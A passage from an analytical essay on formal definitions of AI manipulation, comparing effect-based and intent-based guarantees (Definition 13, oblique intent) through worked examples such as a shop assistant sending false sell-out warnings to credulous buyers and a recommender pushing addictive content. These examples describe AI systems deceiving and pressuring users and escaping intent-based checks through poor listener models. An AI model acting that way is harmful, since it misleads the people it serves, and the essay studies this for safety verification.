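# Whether intent-based definitions of manipulation avoid the problem of the most credulous listener

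## Guarantees against manipulation and the most credulous listener

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion as a form of influence, but they disagree about its boundaries. This disagreement now matters in practice to the makers of AI systems, because a chatbot or recommender system changes what people believe and do, and much of that change is the system's purpose. Google DeepMind (2026) describes harmful manipulation as altering people's thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways", and contrasts it with a model giving someone the facts for a well-informed healthcare decision, which a useful rule against manipulation must still allow.

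Some researchers want a guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits. A proof about manipulation needs a definition of it. Under an effect-based definition, an output is manipulative because of what it does to the listener, while under an intent-based definition, it is manipulative because of what the system aims at in producing it. People's beliefs and choices are the things worth protecting, which seems to favor an effect-based definition. But people differ enormously in how they respond to the same words, and if the guarantee has to hold for someone who believes anything, the system apparently cannot say anything. The question is whether an intent-based definition avoids this problem, and what drawbacks it has. If it does not avoid the problem, developers may have to give up on proofs about conversation or accept proofs that leave some people out.

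### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and the specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces an auditable proof or, failing that, a bound on the probability of a violation. Because the check is relative to the world model, even a sound proof leaves people unprotected if the model is wrong about them.

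Some specifications need no world model. A verifier can check a ban on printing a certain password from the system's inputs and outputs alone. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers more often care about outcomes, such as a chatbot never offering harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the world and on the person who takes it. Whether a message breaks an effect-based rule against manipulation depends on the same things. To check that no message leaves a user with a belief the evidence does not support, the verifier needs a listener model, which describes how a person's beliefs or choices respond to each message.

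Nobody has an accurate model of the listener, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose a nondeterministic world model instead, which lists a set of possible behaviours for each human. The verifier must then validate the specification for every behaviour in the set. This gives a worst-case guarantee that holds for every listener model in a stated class. A developer who is unsure what users are like can make the class wide enough to include all the candidates. At the most rigorous end of their scale of world models, the specification must hold in all possible worlds. They think that level of rigour might suit a system's sensors but is out of reach for social phenomena.

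### Every message fails for some listener

Take a single claim, H, say that a new medicine reacts badly with one the user already takes. The system can send any message m from some set, and silence counts as a member of the set. Let w(m) be the degree of belief in H, between 0 and 1, that the evidence in m warrants for a person with an agreed starting point. A listener is any function b that assigns a degree of belief b(m) to each message. The specification fixes a tolerance ε and requires

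|b(m) − w(m)| ≤ ε

for every message the system might send and every listener in the class.

If the class contains all such functions, every message m breaks the bound for any tolerance below one half. When w(m) is one half or less, the class contains a listener with b(m) = 1, and when w(m) is more than one half, it contains a listener with b(m) = 0. The gap is at least one half in both cases. This holds whatever the message says, so no system satisfies the specification. "Possibly, ask your pharmacist" fails just as an outright lie does, because some function maps it to certainty. Silence also fails, because some listener takes it as proof.

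The most credulous listener accounts for only part of this problem. If a guarantee must cover someone who becomes certain of whatever a message supports, it rules out all evidence that warrants less than 1 − ε confidence. It still allows near-conclusive evidence, because certainty is then almost right. The guarantee rules out that evidence too if it must also cover a contrarian, who concludes the opposite of what he hears. The set of all functions also contains a listener who is wrong by at least a half about every message, so tolerating occasional violations doesn't help, because violations occur every time with that listener.

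An obvious fix is to compare belief with what it would have been had the system stayed silent, and to require |b(m) − b(silence)| ≤ ε, but only silence meets this requirement when ε < 1. Silence has a gap of zero for every listener, while for any other message the class contains a listener with b(silence) = 0 and b(m) = 1. Comparing the change in belief with the change that the evidence warrants has the same result, since some listener moves the full distance in the wrong direction. If the guarantee permits violations with probability δ, the system may speak with probability at most δ.

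Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach a similar result about preferences, with a far smaller class. They model a person whose reward function, the standard by which he judges what the system does, can shift in response to the system's actions. In their running example the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores each exposure at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would score it at +100. One candidate rule is that Bob's reward function must evolve just as it would if the system did nothing. In most of their examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy. A milder rule, which they call unambiguous desirability, lets a policy π pass if

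EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where θ ranges over the reward functions the person could come to have and EU is expected total reward. Inaction always passes, and in Bob's case nothing else does. Two reward functions are enough to produce this, and the system could actually bring about either of them. How bad things get depends on how far the reward functions disagree: where they all favour an action over inaction, it passes.

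### What model checkers mean by vacuity

The word "vacuous" has a narrower meaning in formal verification than it would have if applied to these guarantees. A model checker is a program that decides whether a system satisfies a property written in temporal logic. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example of the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds vacuously in a system where no request ever occurs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) points out that a successful run of the checker therefore does not show that the system meets the requirement its designers had in mind. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the term to the hand-written checks that AI agents' output has to pass, where there is no automatic test for a meaningless pass.

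A vacuity detector would not have caught either of the failures above. Under the bound on warranted belief, the checker reports a violation and gives a listener as the counterexample, so there is no vacuous pass to detect. Under the bound on change from silence, the silent system passes because its effect is zero. That pass is vacuous in the model checkers' sense only if someone rewrites the specification as a conditional, "whenever the system sends a message, belief stays within the tolerance". A system that never sends a message satisfies this for the same reason as the system without requests. The argument about manipulation depends on a broader sense of "vacuous", in which a guarantee is vacuous if no useful system can satisfy it or if it holds only for trivial reasons, such as the system saying nothing.

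### A class with three kinds of listener

Suppose the developer stops trying to cover all functions and considers only people who reason correctly except that they may count the same evidence more than once. This can easily happen when two websites quote the same study and a reader takes them for two studies. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a person starts with a belief of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and the message carries evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 3 to 1 and the warranted belief is 0.75.

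| Times the listener counts the evidence | Odds on the claim | Belief | Distance from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee holds only for the listeners in the table who count the evidence once. The system, the message and the tolerance are the same in every row, so whether the guarantee holds depends only on the class of listeners it covers. A listener who ignores the evidence also fails, because they stay at 0.5, which is 0.25 below the warranted 0.75. A developer who does not want to be responsible for stubborn users would have to make the bound one-sided. Raising the tolerance to 0.25 would make the guarantee hold for every listener in the table, including one who becomes completely certain on evidence that warrants only 0.75, which is the overconfidence the bound is meant to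 prevent.

A limit on how far the message may move a listener from where silence would leave them does even worse. The listener who counts once moves from 0.5 to 0.75, a change of 0.25 against a tolerance of 0.1, so the rule forbids the message even for the only person in the table whom the message simply informs.

A guarantee can have real content if it covers a bounded class of listeners. If the developer knew that nobody counts evidence more than three times, then at a tolerance of 0.1 the system could pass on weak evidence, with likelihood ratios up to about 1.2, and strong evidence, with ratios from about 9. It would have to withhold everything in between, which includes a lot of ordinary advice. But that limit on overcounting is an empirical claim about people that the verifier takes as given.

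In formal methods, a class that is too broad rather than too narrow is called a sound overapproximation. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that everything in such a model must be true but need not be exact, as when a model gives a temperature only as below 50 degrees. In her biological example, screening out every virus whose proteins could get it into a human cell would stop the dangerous ones but also some helpful gene therapies. The loss would be much greater for conversation, and Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that do not average out over large numbers. In the comments on her essay, one critic asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are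 safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, but conceded that nobody knows a good value of N. No useful value exists for the class of all listeners, because a single yes-or-no bit can take some listener from disbelief to certainty.

### Armstrong's argument about low-impact AI

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, ran into a problem with the same structure in work on low-impact AI, meaning a system that does its task and changes little else. A purely formal definition of "little" might require the change to be small according to every utility function, that is, every way of scoring outcomes. Armstrong objects that for any action, someone can write down a utility function that rates it as the worst possible. For example, a utility function could award 100 points if a certain room has no yellow light in it during a certain hour, and impose an astronomically large penalty if it has one.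 Under that function, starting a nuclear war has less impact than switching on a yellow light in that room during that hour. An AI that had to be low-impact for every utility function could therefore do nothing.

Defenders of impact measures replied that designers choose which functions to use and can leave out contrived ones, and that a few simple functions may capture most of what people mean by impact. Another commenter shared Armstrong's doubts about impact measures but objected when he extended the argument to other safety properties, noting that programming-language researchers mostly get decent results on problems that no method solves in full generality. Armstrong answered that picking out the reasonable functions already requires some human values, a view he based mainly on his own failed attempts to do without them. He thought picking them out was still easier than writing down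 everything people want, since people of very different politics agree that a low-impact robot should not smash the vases and need not preserve the air currents in the room.

The reply partly applies to listeners too. Developers don't have to protect a hypothetical listener who becomes certain about a medicine after hearing "good morning". But while nobody has a utility function centered on yellow lights, many people count evidence twice, and some are very credulous. Very credulous people most need protection from manipulation, so excluding them from the class makes the proof work but removes much of the reason for wanting it.

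Considering only perfect reasoners does not settle the matter either. Suppose a saver expects fund A to return 1 per cent and fund B 2 per cent, when the true figures are 0.5 and about 0.67. The saver is too hopeful about both but ranks them correctly. An adviser then shows the saver a long and accurate record of fund B alone. The saver lowers the estimate for B to 0.67, leaves A at 1, and buys A, the worse fund. Both estimates follow from the figures shown, so they satisfy a bound on warranted belief. Most people would call this manipulation if the adviser earns a commission on A. If the adviser merely had no figures for A, it was bad luck, even though the effect on the saver is the same.

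A developer who wants a guarantee that a useful system can meet therefore has three options. The first is to restrict the class of listeners and defend the restriction. The second is to average over a population. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this when it measures effects on the attitudes and behaviour of study participants, as does the law in some fields when it judges a claim by its effect on an average listener. The third is to define manipulation by what the system aims at. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a related rule for their chatbot, against advice that the AI itself "believes" to be harmful. They observe that checking this rule requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult for black-box models.

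### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation have relied on several criteria, including intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the literature along four axes.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. A recommender system that earns reward from engagement may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to look for incentives. These diagrams mark the system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity that training optimizes. If a path runs from the decisions through a user's mood to the reward, the system has an incentive to control the user's mood, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. Manipulative behaviour can also arise without such a path, for example when a language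 model learns it by imitating internet text.

Intent is supposed to separate a system that reliably acts on its incentives from one that manipulates by accident. Carroll and Chan's team adopt a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about machine minds or moral status. There is no consensus on how to test for intent, and the formal definitions they review mostly require access to the system's utility function and its model of the world, which can't be read directly from a language model. However, a definition that left out intent and used only the other axes would count some accidents as manipulation, since a system trying random actions during training might once do something covert, harmful and well rewarded.

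Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and Chan's team think manipulation probably requires it, because someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Covertness is hard to measure because users may be mistaken about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to answer yes.

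Judging whether a system harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The person's initial state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when they read the news. Some researchers instead use the changes a person would have undergone without the system, but for a recommender, "without the system" could mean no platform, random recommendations, or a competitor's product. It is also unclear whether this baseline is the right standard if people would have drifted towards more polarized views without the system.

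Whether influence is covert or harmful depends partly on the listener, so a definition that includes covertness and harm again needs a model of the listener. Some researchers have proposed dropping harm and counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and Chan's team object, citing a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more. The program has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive, and a student can knowingly ask for this influence.

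## Formal definitions of intent and the listener they still model

A developer who wants to prove that a system never intends to manipulate anyone needs a definition of intent that a verifier can apply. The definition Carroll and Chan's team adopted is too loose for a proof, and ordinary usage helps little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something later, doing something intentionally, and acting with a further intention, such as typing in order to finish an article. The further intention matters most for manipulation, because a friend and a salesman can send the same message for different reasons.

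Computer scientists have not agreed on a formal definition of intent, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes as an open question. The paper recalls that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt to formalize it the road to hell. One tradition, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, builds software agents out of explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that such frameworks usually take intention as given and do not combine easily with learning from data. They belong to a line of work that uses a counterfactual test for intent: would the agent still have acted this way if the outcome had been going to happen anyway?

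### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by the causal models and circumstances it considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and the utility it assigns to each possible outcome. A causal model is a set of variables linked by equations, so one can set a variable to a chosen value and work out what follows. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

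Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of his action if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. An example shows why this definition is not quite enough. Louis can plant a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he values each of their deaths at 50 units. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Under the rough definition, he therefore intends neither death.

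The full definition therefore looks at outcomes in groups. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if some set O′ that contains O satisfies

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ as a would have left it)

and no smaller part of O′ does. EU is expected utility by the agent's own lights, and the maximum runs over the alternative actions a′ in a reference set. If we ignore the risk of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis. Staying at home is worth 50 if one of the two dies anyway and 100 if both do, so the smallest set that works contains both deaths, and he intends both. If instead only Rufus's death had any value to him, that death alone would satisfy the inequality. The minimality condition would then keep Sibella's death out, as a side effect.

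The choice of reference set can change what an agent counts as intending. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school or clinic he supports at one unit and pays one unit of overhead for any programme. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8. Programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics, for a total of 6. He chooses programme 1. If five schools were going to be supported whatever he chose, programme 2 would be worth 9 and he would switch, so with programme 2 as the reference, the definition implies that he intends only to support schools. This seems wrong, since he cares about clinics just as much. If the only alternative in the reference set is doing nothing, he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using whatever is the default, and sometimes adding the action society regards as moral, but they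 accept that people may disagree about the right model. For a chatbot, the reference could be silence, a plain statement of the facts, or every other message it could send.

This definition identifies the variables an agent means to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung means to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a definition of intending a particular outcome, which must be the best for the agent among those it thinks possible. They admit that the second definition fits uncertain actions badly, since someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to.

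Checking intent may also take a lot of computing, because a verifier has to search through sets of outcomes and the subsets of each set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem is intractable, though it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent's utility.

### Ashton's requirements

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from the criminal law of England and the United States. Ashton is concerned with self-taught algorithms that do things that would be crimes if a person did them with the required state of mind. He wants owners to be able to check for such intent before deployment, and courts to check for it afterwards. His 2021 text lists twelve requirements for a definition. Ward and colleagues use a list of seven, which covers most of the same points.

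Two of the seven requirements concern what the agent knows. An agent can intend only results that it foresees, which excludes freak accidents, and intent depends on the agent's own estimates of what causes what. Under two more, an agent can intend a foreseeable result even if it is unlikely or never happens. An assassin who fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, still intends to kill. Another requirement, means-end consistency, is that an agent who intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The commitment requirement is that an agent intends a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to taking them. The remaining requirement is that a foreseen side effect can count as indirectly intended.

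Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions. The agent has alternatives, it can observe or infer the result, it foresees that its action can cause the result, and it aims at the result. In the 2021 text, the last condition can also be met without an explicit aim, if the agent had another action that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. For example, a court does not need a confession to find intent when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires.

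This alternative brings back the original difficulty when applied to conversation. Almost any informative message is foreseeably more likely than silence to leave some listener with a false belief, so a system that informs people would count as intending to mislead them. Ashton sees the same danger with autonomous vehicles. A very safe vehicle might decide never to leave the garage, so the designer has to balance the rule against the vehicle's task, which the definition itself does not do. An intent-based definition needs a stricter account of aim to help with the credulous listener.

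### Definition 13

Ward and colleagues give a formal definition of intent, building on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They begin with the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. They formalize this with a structural causal influence model, a causal influence diagram with equations added. Random background factors account for everything that the decision does not determine. A setting is one full assignment of values to these factors, and a policy is a rule for choosing the decision from what the system observes. Given a policy and a setting, the equations determine every other variable.

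The main definition is Definition 13 in the longer version of their paper. A system follows policy π, REF(π) is a set of policies it could have followed instead, and O is a set of variables in the model. The system intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if the following three conditions hold.

1. Some set of variables Y contains O, and each variable V in Y has its own set of settings w(V). The setting e belongs to w(V) for every V in O.
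2. Some policy π̂ in REF(π) satisfies EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂; Y as under π in W), where W is the collection of all the sets w(V).
3. The inequality fails for every smaller choice of Y or of any w(V).

The left side of the inequality is what the system expects to get from its actual policy, π. The right side is what it would expect from another policy if, in the chosen settings, each variable in Y took the value that π would have given it. In all other settings, those variables take the values they would have under the other policy. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the system's reason for preferring π was to get those values in the chosen settings. The third condition removes anything that was not part of that reason.

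Intent is specific to a setting because an agent may want different things in different circumstances. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to enemy submarines to steer them into a minefield. He intends them to go east or west, depending on where the mines are. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine hits a mine anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that, even though he wanted it to happen.

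Ward and colleagues' running example is a recommender rewarded for watch-time. The user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which he prefers. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches if the content matches his preference or is addictive, and in either case the system's utility is 1. If he doesn't watch, it is 0. They conclude that a system which shows addictive content intentionally causes the user to watch, because if he were going to watch anyway, any other policy would do as well.

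The same example shows what Definition 13 corrects in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system but one it cannot influence. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends to bring about only the best outcome it thinks possible. The recommender would then intend the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, which it cannot bring about, and would not intend the waking viewing for which it chose the content. Definition 13 reverses both results. When the user is asleep, the outcome is the same under every policy, so helping the other policy in that setting changes nothing, and the third condition excludes the setting.

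The result still depends on the reference policies. When the addictive policy is compared with always showing comedy, the alternative scores 0.5. If drama lovers were going to watch anyway, always showing comedy would score 1, so the system intentionally causes them to watch. When the helpful policy is the only alternative, it already scores 1, so the empty set satisfies the inequality and the third condition leaves no intended outcome. The system is indifferent between the two policies, even though people who worry about addictive content presumably want exactly this comparison. If matched content failed to hold 5 per cent of users while addictive content held everyone, the system would have a reason to prefer the addictive policy, and by Definition 13 it would intentionally cause those users to watch.

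By the same argument, the helpful policy also intentionally causes watching. As with the mathematics tutor, intending to influence someone is not enough for manipulation, so a definition has to specify which intended outcomes are objectionable.

### One listener model instead of all of them

The recommender's model includes a listener model, which is an equation that gives the user's response to each kind of content. Ward and colleagues also describe a user whom addictive content does not tempt. They represent him by replacing only that equation with one under which he watches only content that matches his preference. An effect-based guarantee that covered both users would have to hold under both equations, and a worst-case guarantee over all listeners would have to hold under every possible equation.

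Definition 13 uses only the equation in the system's own model of the world. Listeners still differ within that model, but each type has a probability, so a very credulous type counts in proportion to how common the system believes it to be. A listener whom the system does not expect cannot make an honest message manipulative. If a patient hears "possibly, ask your pharmacist" and becomes certain that two medicines react badly, that belief is not part of the system's reason for sending the message, unless the system foresaw such patients and gained from their certainty. In this sense an intent-based definition avoids the problem of the most credulous listener, and informative messages can count as non-manipulative.

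### A constructed example with two kinds of buyer

The following example is constructed for illustration. An online shop's sales assistant can send either the plain facts about a product or a false warning that it is about to sell out. Plain facts lead to a sale with probability 0.4, whoever the buyer is. The false warning sells with probability 1 to a credulous buyer and 0.2 to a sceptical one, who resents the pressure. The system maximizes sales and cannot tell in advance which kind of buyer it has. If it believes that a share q of buyers are credulous, it expects the warning to sell with probability

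q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q.

This exceeds 0.4 only when q is above 0.25, so the system uses the warning only if it believes more than a quarter of buyers are credulous.

If it believes that half are, the warning yields 0.6 and the system sends it. To apply Definition 13, I treat the probability of a sale as the utility and the buyer's type as the only random setting, and I assume the message affects sales only by making the buyer feel hurried ("felt urgency"). The reference policy is to send plain facts. The table shows what plain facts would yield if some buyers felt the urgency anyway.

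| Buyers who feel the urgency anyway | Expected sales from plain facts | Compared with 0.6 from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | Lower |
| Sceptical only | 0.3 | Lower |
| Credulous only | 0.7 | Higher |
| Both | 0.6 | Equal, but a smaller set already suffices |

If credulous buyers felt urgency anyway, the system could send plain facts and sell to all of them while keeping its better odds with sceptics, for an overall sale probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The system therefore intended credulous buyers to feel urgency, but not sceptical buyers, because urgency in sceptics reduces sales.

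The verdict depends on the system's model of its customers, not on who the customers are. If no actual buyer is credulous, the system still intended to hurry credulous buyers, which fits Ashton's requirement that intent not depend on success. If the system sends plain facts and one actual buyer panics, it did not intend the panic, provided its model contains no such buyer.

Credulous buyers may be protected only by luck, though. Suppose the system believes that only 10 per cent of buyers are credulous. Sending everyone the warning would give expected sales of 0.28, so it sends everyone plain facts instead. By Definition 13, with the warning as the alternative, it intends to keep the sceptics calm. It does not intend to keep credulous buyers calm, and would sell more if they were hurried. If it could recognize a buyer's type from past purchases, as the recommender recognizes a preference for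 comedy, it would send the warning to the credulous tenth and facts to everyone else. Expected sales would rise to 0.46, and it would intend the urgency every time it sent the warning. The 25 per cent threshold would no longer apply, and the same policy would increase sales even if only one buyer in a thousand were credulous.

### Guarantees that cover every belief

A verifier that does not know what the system believes about buyers might ask for a stronger guarantee that the system never intends to make anyone feel false urgency, whatever it believes. This guarantee must hold even if the system believes that all buyers are credulous. Under that belief, the warning yields 1 and plain facts yield 0.4, so a system that maximizes sales sends the warning and intends buyers to feel false urgency. A sales-maximizing system therefore cannot satisfy the guarantee if it can send the warning.

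If the rule covers every intended false belief, making the false warning unavailable to the system would not be enough. Take any message m that the system sends and any alternative m′. In some possible listener model, m gives the buyer a false belief, m′ does not, and the buyer buys only if he holds that belief. For a system with this model, m has value 1 and m′ has value 0. If the buyer were going to hold the false belief anyway, m′ would also have value 1. The system therefore intended the false belief, even if m is a plain fact that sensible people would understand. The same argument applies when m is silence.

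The same worst-case problem arises here, but over possible beliefs about listeners rather than over the listeners themselves. Ward and colleagues prove a general result that explains why. Whenever the diagram has a path from the decision through some outcome to the system's utility, there are equations and probabilities under which some policy intentionally causes that outcome. A system would avoid the problem if its utility did not depend in any way on the buyer's beliefs, but a seller's utility does depend on them.

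It still helps to define manipulation by a system's beliefs about listeners rather than by the listeners themselves. A developer can't choose its customers, but the system has particular beliefs, and the guarantee needs to hold only for those. Ashton is hopeful about finding these beliefs because one can look inside an algorithm, unlike a defendant. Ward and colleagues think the causal models of real AI systems are difficult to examine, and propose a behavioural test instead. Ashton also points out that some learning algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so a verifier may find no listener model to inspect.

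A developer could also restrict the class of beliefs. If the shop's assistant cannot tell buyers apart and never believes that more than a quarter of them are credulous, it never has a reason to prefer the false warning. But if half the customers really are credulous, the assistant's estimate will rise towards one half as it learns from its sales records, and will pass the threshold. The guarantee would then hold only while the assistant was wrong about its customers. To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to stop the assistant from learning about them.

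### Systems that model the listener badly

A system can also mislead people without intending to because it is ignorant of its effect on them. Ward and colleagues' Theorem 14 establishes that if a system intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own causal model. An actual cause is, roughly, something without which the outcome would not have happened, possibly with some other facts held fixed. It follows, as Corollary 15 states, that if an outcome in some setting is the same under every policy in the system's model, the system does not intentionally cause it with any policy. A system therefore cannot intend an outcome it does not believe it can affect.

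Often this is the right result. Ward and colleagues, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, discuss a man who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't run over the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle.

The result is less welcome for the sales assistant if its model is changed so that buyers feel hurried or calm because of their own circumstances, whatever message they receive. Suppose it also gets a small bonus for short messages, and the false warning is shorter than the facts. It then sends the warning every time to get the bonus, and every credulous buyer feels hurried and buys. By Corollary 15, the system intended neither the hurry nor the purchases, though the buyers are exactly as badly off as they were with the earlier system,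 whose model included the warning's effect on them.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes a similar objection to the philosophical view that manipulation requires an intention to trick someone. On that view, influence by an AI system with no intention, or only an opaque one, doesn't count as manipulation even when it seems to be. Ashton suggests that an algorithm might strategically misjudge likelihoods to avoid directly intending a crime, but thinks it more likely that it would make no prediction at all. Neither possibility requires bad faith from the developer. A company that trains an AI seller on sales alone, without requiring it to predict what customers believe, may end up with a system that has no model of the listener in which to find intent.

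A system can also make the opposite error and wrongly believe its customers are gullible. It then intends to mislead them even if the attempt could never work. Ashton notes that the law also recognizes that people can intend the impossible if they believe it is possible, and worries about condemning algorithms for plans too unrealistic to hurt anyone.

One remedy is to judge the system by the beliefs it ought to have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this for blame, which they define separately from intention. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who has not read the warnings may sincerely think a drug safe for a patient with a heart condition. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would assess blame using the probabilities the person should have had. If a verifier did the same for manipulation, ignorance of its buyers would no longer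 excuse the assistant. But someone would have to write down the listener model that a competent seller ought to have. This is easier than covering every listener, since one reasonable model is enough, perhaps with probabilities over several types. It still requires an accurate enough account of people, which developers hoped not to need.

Another remedy is to look for intent in the people who built the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' account to design. On this version, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its architecture. Designers usually have more information than their systems about how customers respond to pressure. This definition would cover a company that chose a training method because it produced pushy sellers, but not one that did not expect them.

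### Direct intent and foreseen side effects

Even a system with an excellent model of its listener can cause harm that it foresees but does not intend. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. Lawyers call this kind of intent direct, as opposed to indirect or oblique intent, which includes side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. Ward and colleagues' definition meets six of the seven requirements they take from Ashton and leaves out the one about side effects.

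The sceptical buyer in the shop is in the same position as Alice. The system believes half its buyers are sceptics, so it fully expects to send them a false warning, but it would prefer that they not feel the pressure. Harm after the sale is also unintended if the system's utility doesn't depend on anything that happens after the sale. If credulous buyers spend money they needed for rent, such a system intends the purchase and the hurry but not the missed rent.

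Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how someone draws the causal diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where one man's body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, an agent who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, the agent intends the death. Similarly, if the model of the false warning has the message produce a false belief about stock, which produces urgency, which produces a sale, the system intends the false belief as a means. If the message produces urgency directly and the false belief is a separate result, it doesn't. Definition 13 specifies only that the diagram should be the system's own.

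Some researchers want to exclude side effects from what an agent intends. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), for instance, develops a logic that blocks several inferences from intending one thing to intending what accompanies it. Criminal lawyers have mostly wanted to include side effects, because otherwise a defendant could describe almost any harm as a by-product of some other aim. Ashton's main example in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) comes from the Law Commission. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and finds that the bomber intends to collect the money but does not intend to kill the passengers.

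He therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent who intends some outcome o by doing a also obliquely intends a side effect s if, in the agent's own model, either

P(s | a) > C or P(s | a and o) > C,

where C is a threshold between 0 and 1. The second condition deals with an unreliable bomb that has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the plan succeeds they will die, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Apart from identifying an outcome that the agent does intend, the test makes no use of the agent's utility function, which should make it easier to apply.

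Applied to manipulation, oblique intent would fill some of the gap that Definition 13 leaves. If a seller were nearly certain that a particular customer would misunderstand an offer and lose money, it could no longer defend itself by showing that it gained nothing from the misunderstanding.

The difficulty arises when a system has many conversations. Suppose it sends an accurate and useful message, and its listener model correctly predicts that one person in a thousand will misread it. In a single conversation the chance of a misreading is 0.001, far below any sensible threshold, so the system does not obliquely intend it. But if we apply the definition to the system's policy over 10,000 separate conversations, the chance that at least one person misreads the message is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 0.99995. With the threshold C at 0.99, the system obliquely intends that somebody be misled.

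Ashton reports that legal writers have proposed one exception, for an agent whose purpose is to avoid that same result. Their example is a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the fire would otherwise kill the child. The exception might cover a medical warning that confuses a few patients who would have been confused anyway. It does not obviously cover a patient who was taking the right dose until the message arrived. A developer could apply the test one conversation at a time, which would allow the useful message. But the developer would then be accepting that a predictable number of people will be misled, and that credulous people are the most likely to be misled.

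## What a manipulator must aim at

A verifier that could identify a system's intended outcomes perfectly would still need a rule for which ones to forbid, and that rule is hard to specify. Some candidate rules would also forbid influence that people want, such as teaching. Others depend on a model of how the listener thinks or ought to think, though that model doesn't have to cover every listener.

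### Any change in the listener

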